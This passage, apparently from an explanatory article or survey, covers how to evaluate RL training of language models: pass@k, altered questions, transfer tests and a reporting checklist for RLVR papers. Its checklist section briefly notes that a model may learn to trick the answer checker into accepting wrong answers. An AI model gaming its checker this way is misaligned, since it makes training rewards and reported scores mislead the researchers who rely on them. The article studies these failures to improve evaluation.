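2. They switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps little changed, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

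The base model's failures are strong evidence here because all the puzzles test the same skill. If it failed 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below 0.03%. By Li and Liu's practical definition, which depends on how much sampling a researcher can practically do, training created an ability.

With this recipe, the success rate on a harder group of puzzles stayed at zero. The researchers also supplied the test cases, so the self-improvement relied on outside information.

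Help from a teacher can have a similar effect. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems before continuing with GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The result shows that a few teacher solutions can raise pass@256 substantially, but not that a model could have found those solutions alone.

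Models that use tools may also gain new abilities, although the evidence is thinner. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to search for information. On 100 questions where the second search depended on what the first one found, the trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts and the untrained model solved 77. The trained model gained five questions that the untrained one had missed and lost one that it had solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On MATH-500 problems, which were not part of the training, the trained model gained three and lost three.

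Such counts need one more control, a second batch of answers from the untrained model. If that model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 28% chance of not solving it in 256. A second batch would solve most such problems, making them look newly learned even though the model had not changed. Only gains larger than the second batch's are evidence of new ability.

### Changing the questions

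Pass@k shows whether a model can reach an answer, but not whether the skill carries over to different problems. Researchers can test that by altering the questions. New numbers show whether the model has memorized answers, new wording shows whether it depends on familiar phrasing, and a new rule shows whether it follows the problem as stated.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that change a familiar rule. In one question, a car travels 120 km in two hours, and speed is defined as time divided by distance. The right answer is 1/60, but the model applied the usual formula and answered 60. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning scored 74.8% on standard questions and 41.2% on the altered ones. A smaller model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

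The study reports no score for the untrained models on the altered questions, and they might have done just as badly or worse, so these drops don't show that reinforcement learning made the models rigid. Some of the drop could also come from faulty questions, since another language model wrote them. Three doctoral students checked 50 and judged about 95% solvable.

The important comparison is between the gain on the original questions and the gain on the altered ones. Suppose, again with invented scores, that training raises a model from 61% to 71% on the originals and from 35% to 41% on the altered versions. The model gains six points on the altered questions, compared with ten on the originals. The trained model's 30-point drop between the two sets would be misleading on its own, because the model already dropped 26 points before training.

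*Rethinking RL Evaluation* also compared training on a benchmark's practice questions with training directly on its test questions. These are the test scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on practice questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

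The paper concludes that these benchmarks can no longer show whether a model generalizes. But a model that generalized perfectly would produce the same result, because practice questions would teach it everything the test questions could. A model that had mainly learned to format its answers would also produce it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires test problems that are less similar to the practice questions.

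In one experiment, researchers trained models on 2,000 closely related problems, then tested them on five sets of 80 problems that were increasingly different from the training problems. The larger model gained 7.25, 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25 points on the first four sets and lost 2.5 points on the fifth. The decline in gains is fairly convincing, but the loss on the fifth set amounts to only two questions.

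Sun and colleagues tested transfer in more detail by training a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on basic versions of six kinds of problem, it solved 70% to 85% of new basic ones, 50% to 75% of slightly harder ones and less than 10% of the hardest. It also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had learned separately, which it could hardly ever do before. These results are good evidence of learning that extends beyond the practice problems, but the model almost never solved problems with a new kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats its path exactly.

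Researchers studying self-improvement should choose their transfer tasks before training and include one that the method shouldn't affect. If training on geometry raises scores on unrelated history questions by the same amount, the model has probably learned something general about taking tests.

### What papers should report

Gupta and Joshi end their October 2026 survey with a list of what papers on RLVR should report. In plainer terms, it asks for:

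| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Its version and answer-extraction settings, and separately the grader for the final test |
| Checker errors | How often it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, at the start and end of training, and whether deliberate tricks fool it |
| Training | A trusted score alongside the training reward, the final and best checkpoints, pass@1 and pass@k, and variation between seeds |
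| Evaluation | Several model families, random and format rewards, new tests, a check for contamination, and results for individual problems |
| Training without labels | How many rewards were correct, as well as how many voted labels were |
| Data | Checked reference answers, and public code and checker verdicts |

They ask for the checker's error rates at the start and end of training because a checker can get worse as the model changes. In one study they cite, a checker that had no reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

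A single number can summarize both kinds of error:

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin flip. A theoretical analysis in the survey predicts that, if the errors are random, learning slows proportionally as J falls, stops at 0 and reverses below 0. The LLM checker that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones has a J of about 0.5. But J doesn't measure whether the model can learn to cause the errors, so the list also includes attempts to trick the checker.

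Because the survey is about faulty checkers, its list leaves out two important comparison arms, a well-prompted untrained model and voting with the same compute. One of its examples shows why the prompt matters. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. *A Sober Look* had measured the same untrained model at 64.6%, so the apparent gain of 67 points could be closer to seven.

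### Should elicitation count as improvement?

Elicitation is an improvement for people who use a model, because someone with a hard question can't usually pick out the one correct answer among 256. After 450 steps of training, Yue and colleagues' model solved 28.3% of the Omni-MATH test problems on the first try, while the model before that training could solve 69.1% within 256 tries. Further training could therefore more than double first-try accuracy without adding any new solutions.

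Better reliability can also make new tasks possible. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 0.6% of the time. At 95% per step, it will complete the task about 60% of the time. The model could already do every step at the lower reliability, but it could hardly ever finish the task. Elicitation can also prepare a model for further learning, since reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward.

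A paper that says a model taught itself to reason is claiming more than better reliability. A good prompt or a random reward might have brought out the same ability. Training can also make a model worse for some uses. When a program can check every attempt, as with computer code or formal proofs, users can generate hundreds of answers and keep one that works, so a lower pass@256 makes the model less useful to them.

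It seems right to count elicitation as an improvement in the model, but not as evidence that self-improvement can continue indefinitely, because a loop that only elicits abilities the model already has eventually runs out of gains. A paper should say whether its gains come from elicitation or new learning, and compare its method with whichever one gets the same result using the fewest resources.

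### Proofs of open problems

An open problem in mathematics has no published solution for a model to memorize. If an AI system proves one and the proof checker Lean accepts the proof, neither leaked answers nor a lenient judge can explain the success. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi point out that this statement may not express the intended problem, so people still need to compare the two.

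Such a proof is strong evidence of what the whole system can do, but it doesn't show where the ability came from. The decisive step could depend on pre-training, reinforcement learning with human-written answers, self-improvement or a very large number of attempts. To credit self-improvement, researchers would have to test the model from just before that stage on the same problems, with the same tools and computing budget, and count how many it proves.
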